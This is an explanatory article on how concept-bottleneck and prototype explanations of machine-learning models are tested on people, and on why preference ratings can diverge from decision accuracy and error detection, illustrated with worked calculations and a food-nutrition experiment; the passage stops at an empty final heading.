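# The gap between preference ratings and task performance in studies of concept explanations

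## Concept and prototype explanations, and how they are tested on people

A concept explanation justifies a machine-learning model's output by listing the human-understandable features that the model detected or relied on. For example, a model might sort photographs of sparrows into two species, Le Conte's and Savannah. Given a photograph of a Savannah sparrow, it returns the label "Le Conte's sparrow" with a list of six features. It marks a white throat and a warm-coloured eyebrow as present, and a crested head, a warm-coloured chest, plain sides and a striped chest as absent. Only the last entry is wrong, because this bird's chest has dark streaks all over it. A striped chest is one of the marks of a Savannah sparrow, so anyone who compares the list with the photograph can see the error and has a reason to doubt the label. The model and its features come from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models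 Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which includes an example of a similar error, but the outputs for this particular bird are hypothetical.

A prototype explanation uses pictures instead of the words used in concept explanations. It matches parts of the input to example parts stored from the training data, the labelled examples the model learned from. Researchers have tested both kinds of explanation by asking people whether they like an explanation, find it helpful or trust the model more because of it, and by scoring people's decisions against known right answers. The question is whether good ratings go together with good decisions, especially with catching the model's errors, and what researchers should measure if they do not.

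### The concept bottleneck model

The sparrow model is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then computes its label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of model its name and showed how to build the older idea behind it into a modern neural network. The concept encoder, g, takes the input x (here, a photograph) and returns one number per concept. The task predictor, f, takes only those numbers and returns the label y, so y = f(g(x)) and the photograph can affect the label only through the concepts.

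Training such a model requires examples annotated with concepts as well as labels. Koh and colleagues used knee X-rays for which radiologists had recorded ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and bird photographs with 112 attributes for 200 species. Designers can train g and f separately, one after the other, or jointly. In joint training they minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error. If λ is too small, g predicts the concepts less accurately, and the number named "striped chest" becomes a less reliable indicator of a striped chest.

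In the sparrow model, each concept gets a value between −1 (absent) and +1 (present). The task predictor multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results to get a sum s, and converts s into a probability of "Savannah sparrow" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The label is Savannah if the probability is 0.5 or above. The table shows this calculation for the bird above, using simplified weights of +1 for the three Savannah features and −1 for the three Le Conte's features.

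| Concept | Weight | Value from g | Value after the user's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White throat | +1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Crested head | +1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Striped chest | +1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Plain sides | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Weighted sum s | | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Probability of Savannah | | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The last column shows an intervention, in which a user changes a predicted concept value and the model recomputes its label. The user clicks on "striped chest", which changes the value from −0.5 to +1, and f runs again on the altered list without rerunning the encoder g. The label changes to Savannah, which is correct. A user who was mistaken about the chest could just as easily change a correct label to a wrong one.

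An intervention changes a value inside the model and implies nothing about causes in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its estimate of the arthritis. Their own tests of interventions involved no people. A program replaced predicted concepts with the recorded true values, which shows what a nearly faultless corrector could achieve but not how real users would fare. Experiments with real users came later.

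Users also get less information than f does. Bogani and colleagues' interface shows each concept as a box, blue if detected and grey if not, and hides the strength of the detection. Two birds with the same pattern of boxes can therefore receive different labels, and the instructions warn participants of this.

### Concepts found in a finished model

Many models have no bottleneck, and their owners may not want to retrain them, so researchers look for concepts after training. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" label, an analyst collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations, which are the numbers that one of its layers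 produces. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction v, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, represents "striped".

The analyst then checks, for each zebra picture, whether a tiny push of the activations along v would raise the network's zebra score. This is measured by the directional derivative, the dot product of v and the gradient of the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive. Any set of pictures yields some direction, even a meaningless one, so the analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keeps the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

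Other methods produce a weighted list of concepts. The analyst takes a "probe" dataset, images in which people have labelled objects and parts, and fits a formula that predicts the model's output from those labels. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives one such explanation for the label "bedroom". It begins with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table and +1.3 for sky, and includes 37 concepts in all.

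Explanations of this kind come from outside the model's own computation and can misdescribe it. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same model's "hockey arena" label with two probe datasets, the top concepts included grandstand, goal and ice rink with one dataset, and plaything and road with the other. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out that TCAV's directions can be inconsistent from one layer to the next and can mix one concept with another. Researchers also don't know how to intervene on the activations so that only one concept changes. These problems make tests on people harder to interpret, because when participants do badly with an explanation, they may have misused it, or the explanation may be wrong about the model.

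### Prototype networks

Prototype networks build the explanation into the computation, as bottleneck models do, but need no concept labels. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented the standard example, ProtoPNet, and applied it to bird photographs.

1. The first layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches, each a string of numbers.
2. The network compares every patch with every stored prototype. There are ten prototypes for each of 200 species, 2,000 in all. If d is the distance between patch and prototype, the similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a very small number. A near-perfect match gives a high score and a distant one a score close to zero.
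3. For each prototype the network keeps only the best score among the 49 patches.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up, species by species. The species with the highest total becomes the label.

Training moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training image of its own species, so the network can display the prototype as a piece of a photograph. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matches a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matches a stored wing with a score of 4.392. With a weight of 1 each, these two prototypes would add 10.891 to the woodpecker total, to which eight other prototypes also contribute. The weights that let a resemblance to one species count against another start at −0.5, and the last stage of training pushes them towards zero. The label then depends mostly on how closely the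 image resembles the species' own prototypes, and only a little on how it differs from those of other species.

The distance d is measured between strings of numbers, so two patches that are close by that measure may not look alike to a person. The full explanation is also a lot to read, with ten prototypes and their source images, ten heat maps showing where each match lies, and the scores and weights. After pilot studies for *HIVE*, a framework for testing visual explanations on people, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) cut this down to the matched pairs of image parts, so lay participants in such a study judge a simplified version of the explanation.

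### The usual experiment

In a typical experiment, people classify items whose correct labels the researchers know, with varying amounts of help from a model. In the sparrow study, for example, Bogani and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and showed them three example photographs of each species. After two practice rounds, each participant classified ten birds and rated their confidence in each answer. Participants never learned whether their answers were right. The model was wrong on two of the ten birds, one of each species, so its accuracy was 80% for everyone who saw its labels. The five most accurate participants in each condition earned a £5 bonus.

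*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) surveys 121 studies, 81 of which had fewer than 100 participants. Of the 57 studies that reported how much participants knew about the subject matter, 35 used experts.

The conditions are the heart of the design. Bogani and colleagues placed each participant in one of four. For the first 400 people in the sparrow study chance alone decided which; the researchers put the remaining 151 wherever a condition still had too few eligible participants. The four conditions were:

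- no support, in which people decide without any AI;
- label-only support, in which they see the model's prediction but no explanation;
- label plus concepts, in which they also see the six boxes;
- label plus concepts that they can change, which adds interventions.

It may seem natural to compare people who have an explanation with people who have nothing. That comparison cannot show what the explanation does. Suppose people alone get 70% of the birds right and the model gets 80%. Participants who ignore the explanation and copy every label will score 80%, ten points better than people without support, and a study with only those two conditions would credit the explanation with all ten. The total gain is a sum of two parts:

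(explanation − no support) = (label-only − no support) + (explanation − label-only)

The first bracket on the right is the value of the label, and the second is the value of the explanation. A study can measure the second only if it includes a label-only condition.

Without a no-support condition, researchers can't tell whether the AI helps at all, or whether an explanation only undoes harm caused by showing the label alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared no support, a label alone, and a label with an explanation. Its 300 lay participants each made 50 predictions, either about whether a defendant would reoffend or about whether a person had a high income. The explanations were if-then rules, not concepts, but the same reasoning applies to concept explanations. Studies of interventions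 also need to compare concepts that people can change with concepts that they can only read. Bogani and colleagues criticize an earlier study of dermatology experts for lacking a no-support condition, a label-only condition and a condition with fixed concepts, so it could not separate the effects of seeing the label, seeing the concepts and being able to change them.

Comparing an explanation with label-only support doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation's content. People who receive an explanation have more to look at and may pay closer attention, and they may also be well disposed towards explanations of any sort. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) notes that some researchers therefore add a dummy, which is a random or uninformative explanation. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), one group received a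 map that showed the eye-catching regions of each picture but carried no information about the model. If a real explanation outperforms the dummy, its content contributes to the benefit.

Researchers also choose whether each participant sees one condition or all of them. Showing everyone all conditions makes differences in skill between people matter less, but habits from one condition can carry over to the next. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) used this design with 85 clinical participants, who judged 20 chest X-ray cases under each of four conditions, one of which gave the AI's advice without any explanation. The researchers shuffled the order of the conditions and told participants that each involved a different AI.

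### Experts, lay people or nobody

How much an experiment can prove depends on who takes part and what they do. The usual classification of evaluations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which divides them into three groups.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with experts doing the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and researchers check whether the explanation leads to fewer errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline for comparison, which is how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that lay people can do, such as picking the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output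 for a given input. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal property, such as how few features an explanation uses, as a proxy for its quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model being explained.

The X-ray study belongs in the first group and the sparrow study in the second, while much published work has stayed in the third. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms suggesting a test on people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, included one. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and its list of phrases omitted "user study", but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount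 would bring the figure to just 7%.

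## Ratings, task performance and what counts as a gap between them

A test on people can still leave the main question unanswered if researchers collect only ratings and don't score task performance.

### What researchers ask people

"Ratings" covers everything people state about an explanation, the model or their own grasp of it. The table lists the main kinds.

| Kind of rating | Sample question or statement |
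|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | Which of these two explanations better justifies the label? |
| Helpfulness | How much did the list of features help you decide? |
| Satisfaction | This explanation has enough detail. (Agree or disagree) |
| Trust | I am confident in the tool. (Agree or disagree) |
| Felt understanding | I can tell what the system will probably answer. (Agree or disagree) |
| Accuracy given up | How much more accurate would a model without explanations have to be before you switched to it? |

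Side-by-side choices are quick to collect and illustrate the limits of ratings well. In one study design, participants look at 20 images, each classified by two concept bottleneck models. For each image, they see the models' concepts and weights and pick the explanation that seems more informative and faithful. They are asked to consider whether the concepts are visible in the image, whether the weights emphasise the right ones, whether the concepts fit together, and whether they support the predicted class. The task takes about ten minutes, or 30 seconds per pair.

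If 70% of the choices go to model A, the researchers have learned that people like the participants find A's explanations more convincing on similar images. The choices also give some information about the concepts, because anyone can see whether a photograph contains wings or sandy ground. But an explanation is faithful only if it matches what the model computed, and participants who have only the photograph and two lists can't check that. They can judge whether the weights agree with their own idea of what matters. Suppose a model has learned to recognise a bird species by the branches it usually sits on. Participants might well prefer an inaccurate explanation that lists the beak to an accurate one that lists the branch, because the beak seems a more sensible way to identify a bird.

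Participants in such a study don't classify anything, so their choices can't be scored against a right answer. The result can't show that A's explanations help people name birds or notice wrong labels. A neat justification of a wrong label might even count in A's favour. Participants also compare the explanations only with each other, so the preferred one could be less useful than no explanation.

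The question about accuracy is more informative, because people answer it in the same units as performance. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues found that participants preferred a model with explanations to one without, and would switch only if the unexplained model were between 6.2% and 10.9% more accurate. If those figures are percentage points, someone at the upper end would accept about 11 extra errors in every hundred predictions to keep the explanations. That trade is reasonable if the explanations help the person catch at least 11 errors they would otherwise have missed, or if the person wants explanations for some other reason, such as having to justify decisions to a patient. Researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether either condition holds, and people may say in a questionnaire that they would give up more accuracy than they would in practice.

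### Satisfaction scales

Single questions are noisy, so researchers often average the answers to several. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) present a satisfaction scale of eight statements, which users rate from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The statements cover whether users understand the explanation and find it satisfying, detailed enough and complete. They also cover whether it tells users how to use the tool, serves their goals, shows how accurate the tool is, and lets them judge when to trust or distrust it. A more recent paper, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), describes an experiment with all eight statements and a separate questionnaire for trust.

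Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. But some of the eight statements are about liking or usefulness, so an average over all of them can't show whether felt understanding, liking or usefulness went up. Agreement with the statement about judging when to trust the tool records only the person's belief that they can tell right labels from wrong ones. Researchers could test that ability by counting how many wrong labels and how many right labels the person rejects.

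Checks of Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale don't show that people with higher scores perform better. They first asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which candidate statements were essential or useful for measuring satisfaction, then dropped one about irrelevant details that many had found confusing. The answers were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 (this measures how closely answers to different items move together, with a maximum of 1). Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate explanations of things like cruise control. Explanations that experts had written to be good averaged 42.75 points, and deliberately sparse and partly wrong ones averaged 30. The difference was large but, with so few raters, only marginally significant. These results suggest that people give good explanations higher scores than poor ones. Hoffman and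 colleagues list the idea that satisfying explanations improve performance as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, proposed another questionnaire, the System Causability Scale. "Causability" is their term for how well an explanation gives its user a causal understanding. Users rate ten statements, including "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations", again from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of their ratings divided by 50. In the worked example, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated a calculator of heart-disease risk. The ratings added up to 43, giving a score of 0.86.

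Scores on the causability scale are easy to misread because the lowest possible value is 0.2, not zero, and someone who answers "neutral" to everything gets 0.6. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, treat 0.68 as the average response. The number seems to come from the older System Usability Scale, a questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. Holzinger and colleagues give 68 out of 100 as the line between above and below average on that scale, but they give no such line for their own causability scale. The two scores aren't equivalent, since neutral answers give 50 out of 100 on the usability scale. Agreeing with any statement on the causability scale also raises the score, so a participant who tends to agree with whatever they read will produce a high one. The usability scale reduces this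 problem by mixing favourable and unfavourable statements.

Holzinger and colleagues raise another problem with all such scales. The step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", but adding up the numbers treats them as equal.

### Felt understanding

People can feel that they understand a model without being able to predict what it will do. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, measured both in the same 200 people. Their program labelled restaurant reviews positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. Participants studied 20 of its outputs, predicted its output for new sentences, and then rated six statements about how predictable it was. The correlation between the ratings and the number of correct predictions was 0.05, close to zero.

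In the same experiment, some people saw an explanation that marked the important words in colour, and others saw the same information as a bar chart. People who saw the coloured words felt more able to predict the program, but their predictions were no more accurate. In other versions, Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the word scores. People's predictions became worse, but they felt about as able to predict the program as before.

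In a statistical model that adjusted for the other ratings, including trust, people who found the program more predictable did predict its output somewhat better, while people who trusted it more predicted it worse. Predicting a program's output, known as forward simulation, is a proxy task, so these results aren't evidence about decisions. They do show that researchers can't infer what people understand from how much they feel they understand.

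### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude people report, unlike reliance, which is a behavior. Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale has eight statements about such things as whether the tool is predictable, whether it outperforms a novice and whether the user is wary of it. They intended the scale for people who have used the tool for some time, and recommend repeating it during an experiment because trust changes as people see the tool succeed and fail.

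A rise in trust ratings is a good result only if the trust is justified. One of the statements is that the user can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". A participant in Bogani and colleagues' sparrow study who strongly agreed with that would have been wrong, because the model mislabelled two of the ten birds. Hoffman and colleagues themselves stress that mistrust can be as justified as trust, and that a user may rightly trust a system for one task and not for another.

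The shortest trust scales have two questions, one about whether the person trusts the machine's outputs and one about whether they would follow its advice. Hoffman and colleagues label the second "reliance", but the answer is only what the person says they would do. To observe reliance, researchers have to give people advice and record whether they follow it. Someone may say they are wary of a model and still copy its labels, perhaps because the task is dull or they have no better idea.

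The terms also get mixed up in the opposite direction. Furby and colleagues measured trust by agreement with the model, although agreement is a behaviour. In one experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck model. They agreed with the model's initial label 77.5% of the time, and the model was right on 70% of the images. They must therefore have agreed with a wrong label in at least 7.5% of their answers.

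Agreement with a model differs from reliance on it. A dermatologist who would have given the same diagnosis without the model has agreed with it but hasn't relied on it. Researchers can separate the two by recording an answer before the advice appears and another afterwards, the method used for ratios of appropriate reliance.

### Task performance

Task performance is how well people do on the task that the explanation is meant to help with, scored against a known right answer. The usual summary is overall accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It combines two quantities that can move in opposite directions. If a is the model's accuracy on the items in the study, then:

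overall accuracy = a × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

In the sparrow study a was 0.8. Consider three hypothetical participants who differ in how they treat the labels:

- Ann copies every label. Her accuracy is 100% when the model is right and 0% when it is wrong, so her overall accuracy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80.
- Ben gets 95% right when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong, which gives 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80.
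- Cara gets 85% right when the model is right and 60% when it is wrong, which gives 0.68 + 0.12 = 0.80.

All three score 80%, but Cara corrects three times as many errors as Ben, and Ann corrects none. A study that reported only overall accuracy would show no difference between them. If an explanation led people like Ben to perform like Cara, it would greatly improve error detection without changing overall accuracy.

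The value of a also affects who scores higher. If the model were right on only half of the items, Cara would score 72.5% and Ben 57.5%. If it were right on 95% of them, Ben would score about 91% and Cara about 84%. Researchers often choose how many of the model's errors to show, so the proportion in a study may differ from that in real use. An explanation that makes people more suspicious will appear helpful in a study with many errors but may do harm when errors are rare. Overall accuracy is therefore hard to compare between studies with different values of a, and publishing the two component accuracies along with a is more useful.

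Neither component is enough by itself. Someone who contradicted every label in the sparrow study would correct all the errors but get every other bird wrong, for an overall accuracy of 20%. Error detection therefore means rejecting or correcting wrong predictions without also rejecting right ones. When there are only two species, rejecting the wrong label identifies the right one, but with 200 species a person may be sure that the label is wrong and still be unable to name the bird, so researchers have to decide in advance whether rejecting the label counts as detecting the error.

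Accuracy when the model is wrong is usually the less precise of the two figures. Each participant in the sparrow study saw two model errors, so one person's accuracy on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Overall accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't in medicine. Researchers have proposed measures of sensitivity and decision value that account for this.

### Four patterns

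When a study compares two conditions, such as the label alone and the label plus concepts, there is a gap if either ratings or performance favours one condition and the other measure does not. The definition depends on direction because the two measures have no common unit. For example, half a point on a five-point scale can't be compared in size with three percentage points of accuracy.

The table uses invented numbers to show the possible patterns. The model's accuracy is 80% throughout. People rate how helpful the AI support is as a whole, since those who see only the model's label have no explanation to rate.

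| | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Accuracy when the model is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, for comparison | 3.2 | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Ratings rise and performance does not | 3.9 | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| The preferred explanation performs worse | 3.9 | 96% | 5% | 78% |
| Performance rises and ratings do not | 3.2 | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| Both rise | 3.9 | 95% | 50% | 86% |

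These cases have different practical consequences. When ratings rise and performance doesn't change, the explanation may be harmless, and people may have good reasons for wanting it, but their ratings aren't evidence that it helps them decide. When the preferred explanation performs worse, a designer who goes by ratings will pick the version that leads to more errors. When performance rises but ratings don't, the same designer will reject a useful explanation. Schuff and colleagues mention a parallel from teaching, in which Deslauriers and colleagues found that students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less. Ratings lead to the right choice only when both rise, and one such result doesn't guarantee the same for the next explanation.

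Performance can mean overall accuracy or either of its components, so anyone claiming a gap has to specify which. Suppose people liked an explanation that led those who had answered like Ben to answer like Cara. Ratings and accuracy on the model's errors would both rise, but overall accuracy would stay the same.

Showing that performance does not rise is also harder than it sounds. Suppose that participants' accuracy typically varies by about 15 percentage points from one person to the next. With 100 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about four points either way. With 13 in each group, it is about twelve. A study that small can easily miss a gain of five or even ten points, so the absence of a significant difference is weak evidence that the explanation doesn't help. A convincing null result needs a margin narrow enough to rule out any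 gain that would matter in practice.

### Measuring both on the same people

Researchers can show a gap only if they measure ratings and performance in the same people under the same conditions. If one study finds that members of the public like concept explanations of bird photographs, and another finds that doctors diagnose no better with concept explanations of X-rays, the two results may be unrelated. The doctors might have disliked their explanations, and the public might have classified birds better with theirs. The studies also differ in their models, the models' accuracy and the quality of the concepts, and any of these differences could produce the contrast.

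*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a design that avoids the problem by collecting both ratings and scored answers from every participant for the same explanations. Participants read a short text, a question and an explanation from a virtual agent. They rated how well they understood the explanation and whether they agreed with it, and chose one of four answers. After each question they saw the correct answer and their running score, so they could base their trust on results. At the end they completed a trust questionnaire. Participants in the sparrow study had no feedback, so their ratings could reflect only how the help had seemed to them.

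Ratings are hard to compare when each group sees only one version, even in a study that measures both ratings and task performance. In a second experiment by Furby and colleagues, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model's advice, in eight groups of about 13. Among those with the more accurate model, the group that saw concepts gave an average causability score of 0.78. The group that saw no explanations gave 0.74, apparently rating explanations it had never received. That score was as high as those from some of the groups that had concepts and could change them. Furby and colleagues suggest that scores may have been so similar because each participant rated one version and had nothing to compare it with.

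Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, including in how generously they tend to rate, but it doesn't give them a shared standard. A person's "4" for helpfulness depends on what they imagine a better or worse version would be like, which may depend on the version they saw. Two groups can therefore give equal ratings to two versions even if people who saw both would clearly rank one above the other. Eight correct answers out of ten, by contrast, mean the same thing in every group because the right answers are fixed in advance.

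Showing everyone both versions supplies the missing comparison, but people may notice a difference they would otherwise have missed, and they may guess which version the researchers hope they will like. A preference that appears only side by side is real, but it may not predict how content someone would be with the less popular version if it were the only one they had. As a reasonable compromise, researchers can have each person use both versions in random order, score the person's decisions under each, and ask at the end which version they prefer.

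Whether the *people* who give higher ratings perform better is a separate question from whether the better-rated *condition* leads to better performance. The correlation of 0.05 that Schuff and colleagues found is across people. Everyone could rate the more useful of two explanations higher, even if the people who gave higher ratings within each group performed no better than those who gave lower ones. Ratings would then be a good guide for choosing between explanations but a bad one for identifying which users need help. The four patterns are about conditions, so a weak correlation across people is not enough to establish any of them.

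### The precedent in usability research

Researchers who study software interfaces encountered the same problem decades ago. In *Measuring usability* (1994), Nielsen and Levy distinguished how much users like a system from how capably they use it. According to Hornbæk and Law's *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007), Nielsen and Levy compared the two in 57 studies and found that users generally preferred the interface with which they performed best in about three quarters of cases. In 2000, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk disputed the optimistic view that preference tracks performance. They had found no correlation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in one experiment and a selection of conference papers, and they advised researchers to measure all three. Hornbæk and Law then obtained the raw data of 73 studies. In the 39 that measured both effectiveness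 (for example, few errors) and satisfaction, the average correlation was weak, at 0.164, so one measure accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. The correlation was still positive in 86% of those studies. Six studies had also asked people how accurate they thought they had been, and their answers had no reliable connection with their actual accuracy. These results suggest that the better-liked interface is usually the better one, but exceptions are common enough that designers still need to test performance. Some exceptions look like deliberate trade-offs. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by MacLean and colleagues in which people preferred a slower method of entering data, provided that it was no more than 20% slower than the alternative.

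## An experiment in which people preferred the explanation that caught fewer errors

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) collected ratings and scored answers from the same people, and found that they preferred the AI explanation that caught fewer errors. This differs from usability research, where the interface people prefer is usually also the better one.

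### The decision task

Participants answered a yes/no question about each of 24 photographed plates of food, such as whether fat made up 30% or more of the nutrients. Most participants also saw an AI's recommended answer and an explanation. The researchers simulated this AI instead of training a model, and made it wrong on six of the plates.

Each explanation was either a list of the main ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised on the plate or photographs of four plates that the AI treated as similar, all on the same side of the fat threshold. In one error, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which anyone could see by comparing the photograph with the explanation.

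Applying Buçinca and colleagues' results to concept and prototype explanations is an interpretation, because they did not set out to test either. The ingredient lists work much like concept explanations, because an ingredient is a feature people can understand and a wrong one can expose an error, as "striped chest" does in the sparrow model. The similar plates are a looser match for prototype explanations, because they are whole photographs instead of matched parts.

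The researchers recruited 113 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded 11 because of their answers to common-sense questions such as the colour of the sky. Of the remaining 102, 18 had no support, 19 had label-only support and 65 saw explanations. The explanations were lists for 12 plates and similar plates for the other 12, in random order, with three wrong recommendations in each half. These 65 people rated their understanding after every plate, their trust after every four, and the AI's helpfulness at the end of each half. Finally, they chose between the two AIs.

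| | Ingredient lists | Similar plates | Label only | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 | 3.17 | not asked |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 3.65 | 3.26 | not asked |
| Share who preferred it | 63% | 37% | – | – |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% | not reported | – |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% | not reported | – |
| Overall accuracy | about 73% | about 74% | 68% | 46% |

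People trusted the AI more when it gave ingredient lists, and most preferred that version, though the preference was only just significant (p = 0.05). The difference in helpfulness ratings was marginal, but 68% chose the version with lists when they had to say which AI had helped more. People's sense of understanding was about the same with both.

When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 15 percentage points more often with similar plates than with lists. Together, the 65 participants saw 195 wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. They answered correctly on about 123 with similar plates and about 94 with lists. The difference is a little under half an error per person.

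Because the question had only two possible answers, the accuracy figures also show how often people agreed with the AI. With lists, they agreed with 81% of its correct recommendations and 52% of its wrong ones. With similar plates, they agreed with 78% of the correct recommendations and 37% of the wrong ones. Overall, they agreed about 74% of the time with lists and 68% with similar plates. Higher trust ratings therefore went with more agreement, but the extra agreement was mostly with wrong recommendations.

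### Why the totals hide the difference

With an AI that was right 75% of the time, overall accuracy works out as follows:

- lists: 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 ≈ 0.73
- similar plates: 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 ≈ 0.74

Judged by these totals alone, the two explanations would seem equally useful. Schuff and colleagues, apparently referring to this experiment, write that people can prefer an interface that leads to worse task performance. Their claim holds for performance on the AI's errors but not for overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly.

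The overall scores would also change if the AI were more accurate. People scored 3 points higher with lists when the AI was right, and 15 points higher with similar plates when it was wrong. If a is the AI's accuracy and those rates stay the same, lists give the higher overall score when 0.03a is greater than 0.15(1 − a), or when a is above 0.15/0.18, about 83%. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 79% with lists and 77% with similar plates, the less popular explanation, even though they would still catch more errors with similar plates.

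This break-even point is very uncertain, because the difference between 81% and 78% was not statistically significant. If the true difference were one point instead of three, the break-even point would be about 94%. If there were no difference, lists would never be the better choice. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a 95% accurate AI the same way they treated this one, and that all mistakes are equally bad. If following wrong advice were twice as bad as rejecting right advice, the break-even point would be about 91%.

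### Whether the explanations helped

Either kind of explanation was better than none on both ratings and performance. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people with label-only support (an average of 3.56 against 3.17) and found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26). They also answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for label-only support and 46% for no support. A designer who relied only on ratings would have been right to include an explanation, but would have chosen the kind that caught fewer errors.

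The six-point gain over label-only support is less certain than the 15-point difference between the explanations. Only 19 people had label-only support, and the significance test seems to have counted answers instead of people. Its degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of independent observations, were 2,014, and 84 people gave 24 answers each, for a total of 2,016. Some people are consistently more accurate than others, so one person's answers aren't independent, and a test that counts them separately overstates the certainty. If accuracy varied by about 15 points from person to person, the margin of error on the gain would be nearly eight points. The comparison between lists and similar plates avoids both problems, because all 65 people used both and the test counted people.

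The experiment also doesn't show whether either explanation helped people catch more errors than the label alone. The label-only group scored 68% overall, but Buçinca and colleagues did not report how it did on the AI's errors. If the group scored 75% when the AI was right and 48% when the AI was wrong, it would average 68%, and the lists would have added nothing to error detection. Scores of 81% and 29% would also average 68%, but then the lists would have added 19 points.

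People and the AI also did not achieve complementary performance. People with explanations scored about the same as someone who copied every recommendation, which would have earned 75%. Those without support scored 46% on a yes/no question, no better than chance, so the judgements were hard even though the subject was familiar. Yet people shown photographs of similar plates got 63% right when the AI was wrong, which suggests that the photographs gave them information they otherwise lacked.

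### The prediction task

In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same series of plates with the same two kinds of explanation, but instead of making their own decisions, they predicted what the AI would answer, a task called forward simulation. They were told each plate's true fat content, and the explanations no longer revealed the AI's recommendation.

This time people favoured the similar plates, giving them an average trust rating of 3.55, against 3.40 for lists. 58% said they trusted the AI with similar plates more, and 62% said they would rather use it to judge the fat content of food. In the decision task, where people had used the AI for that purpose, 63% had chosen lists.

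Accuracy in the prediction task was 64% with both explanations. On the AI's errors it was 40% with similar plates and 41% with lists, so the task did not show the 15-point difference found in the decision task. The ratings from the prediction task happened to favour the explanation that helped people catch more errors, but in the decision task people preferred the other one. Researchers who ran only the prediction task could not have known which of its results to believe.

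The two experiments had different tasks, different participants, different pay ($2 for predictions and $5 for decisions) and slightly different wording in the explanations. The reversal in preferences therefore comes from comparing two groups of people, whereas the mismatch in the decision task occurred within one group, which preferred one explanation but caught more errors with the other.

### Eleven people thinking aloud

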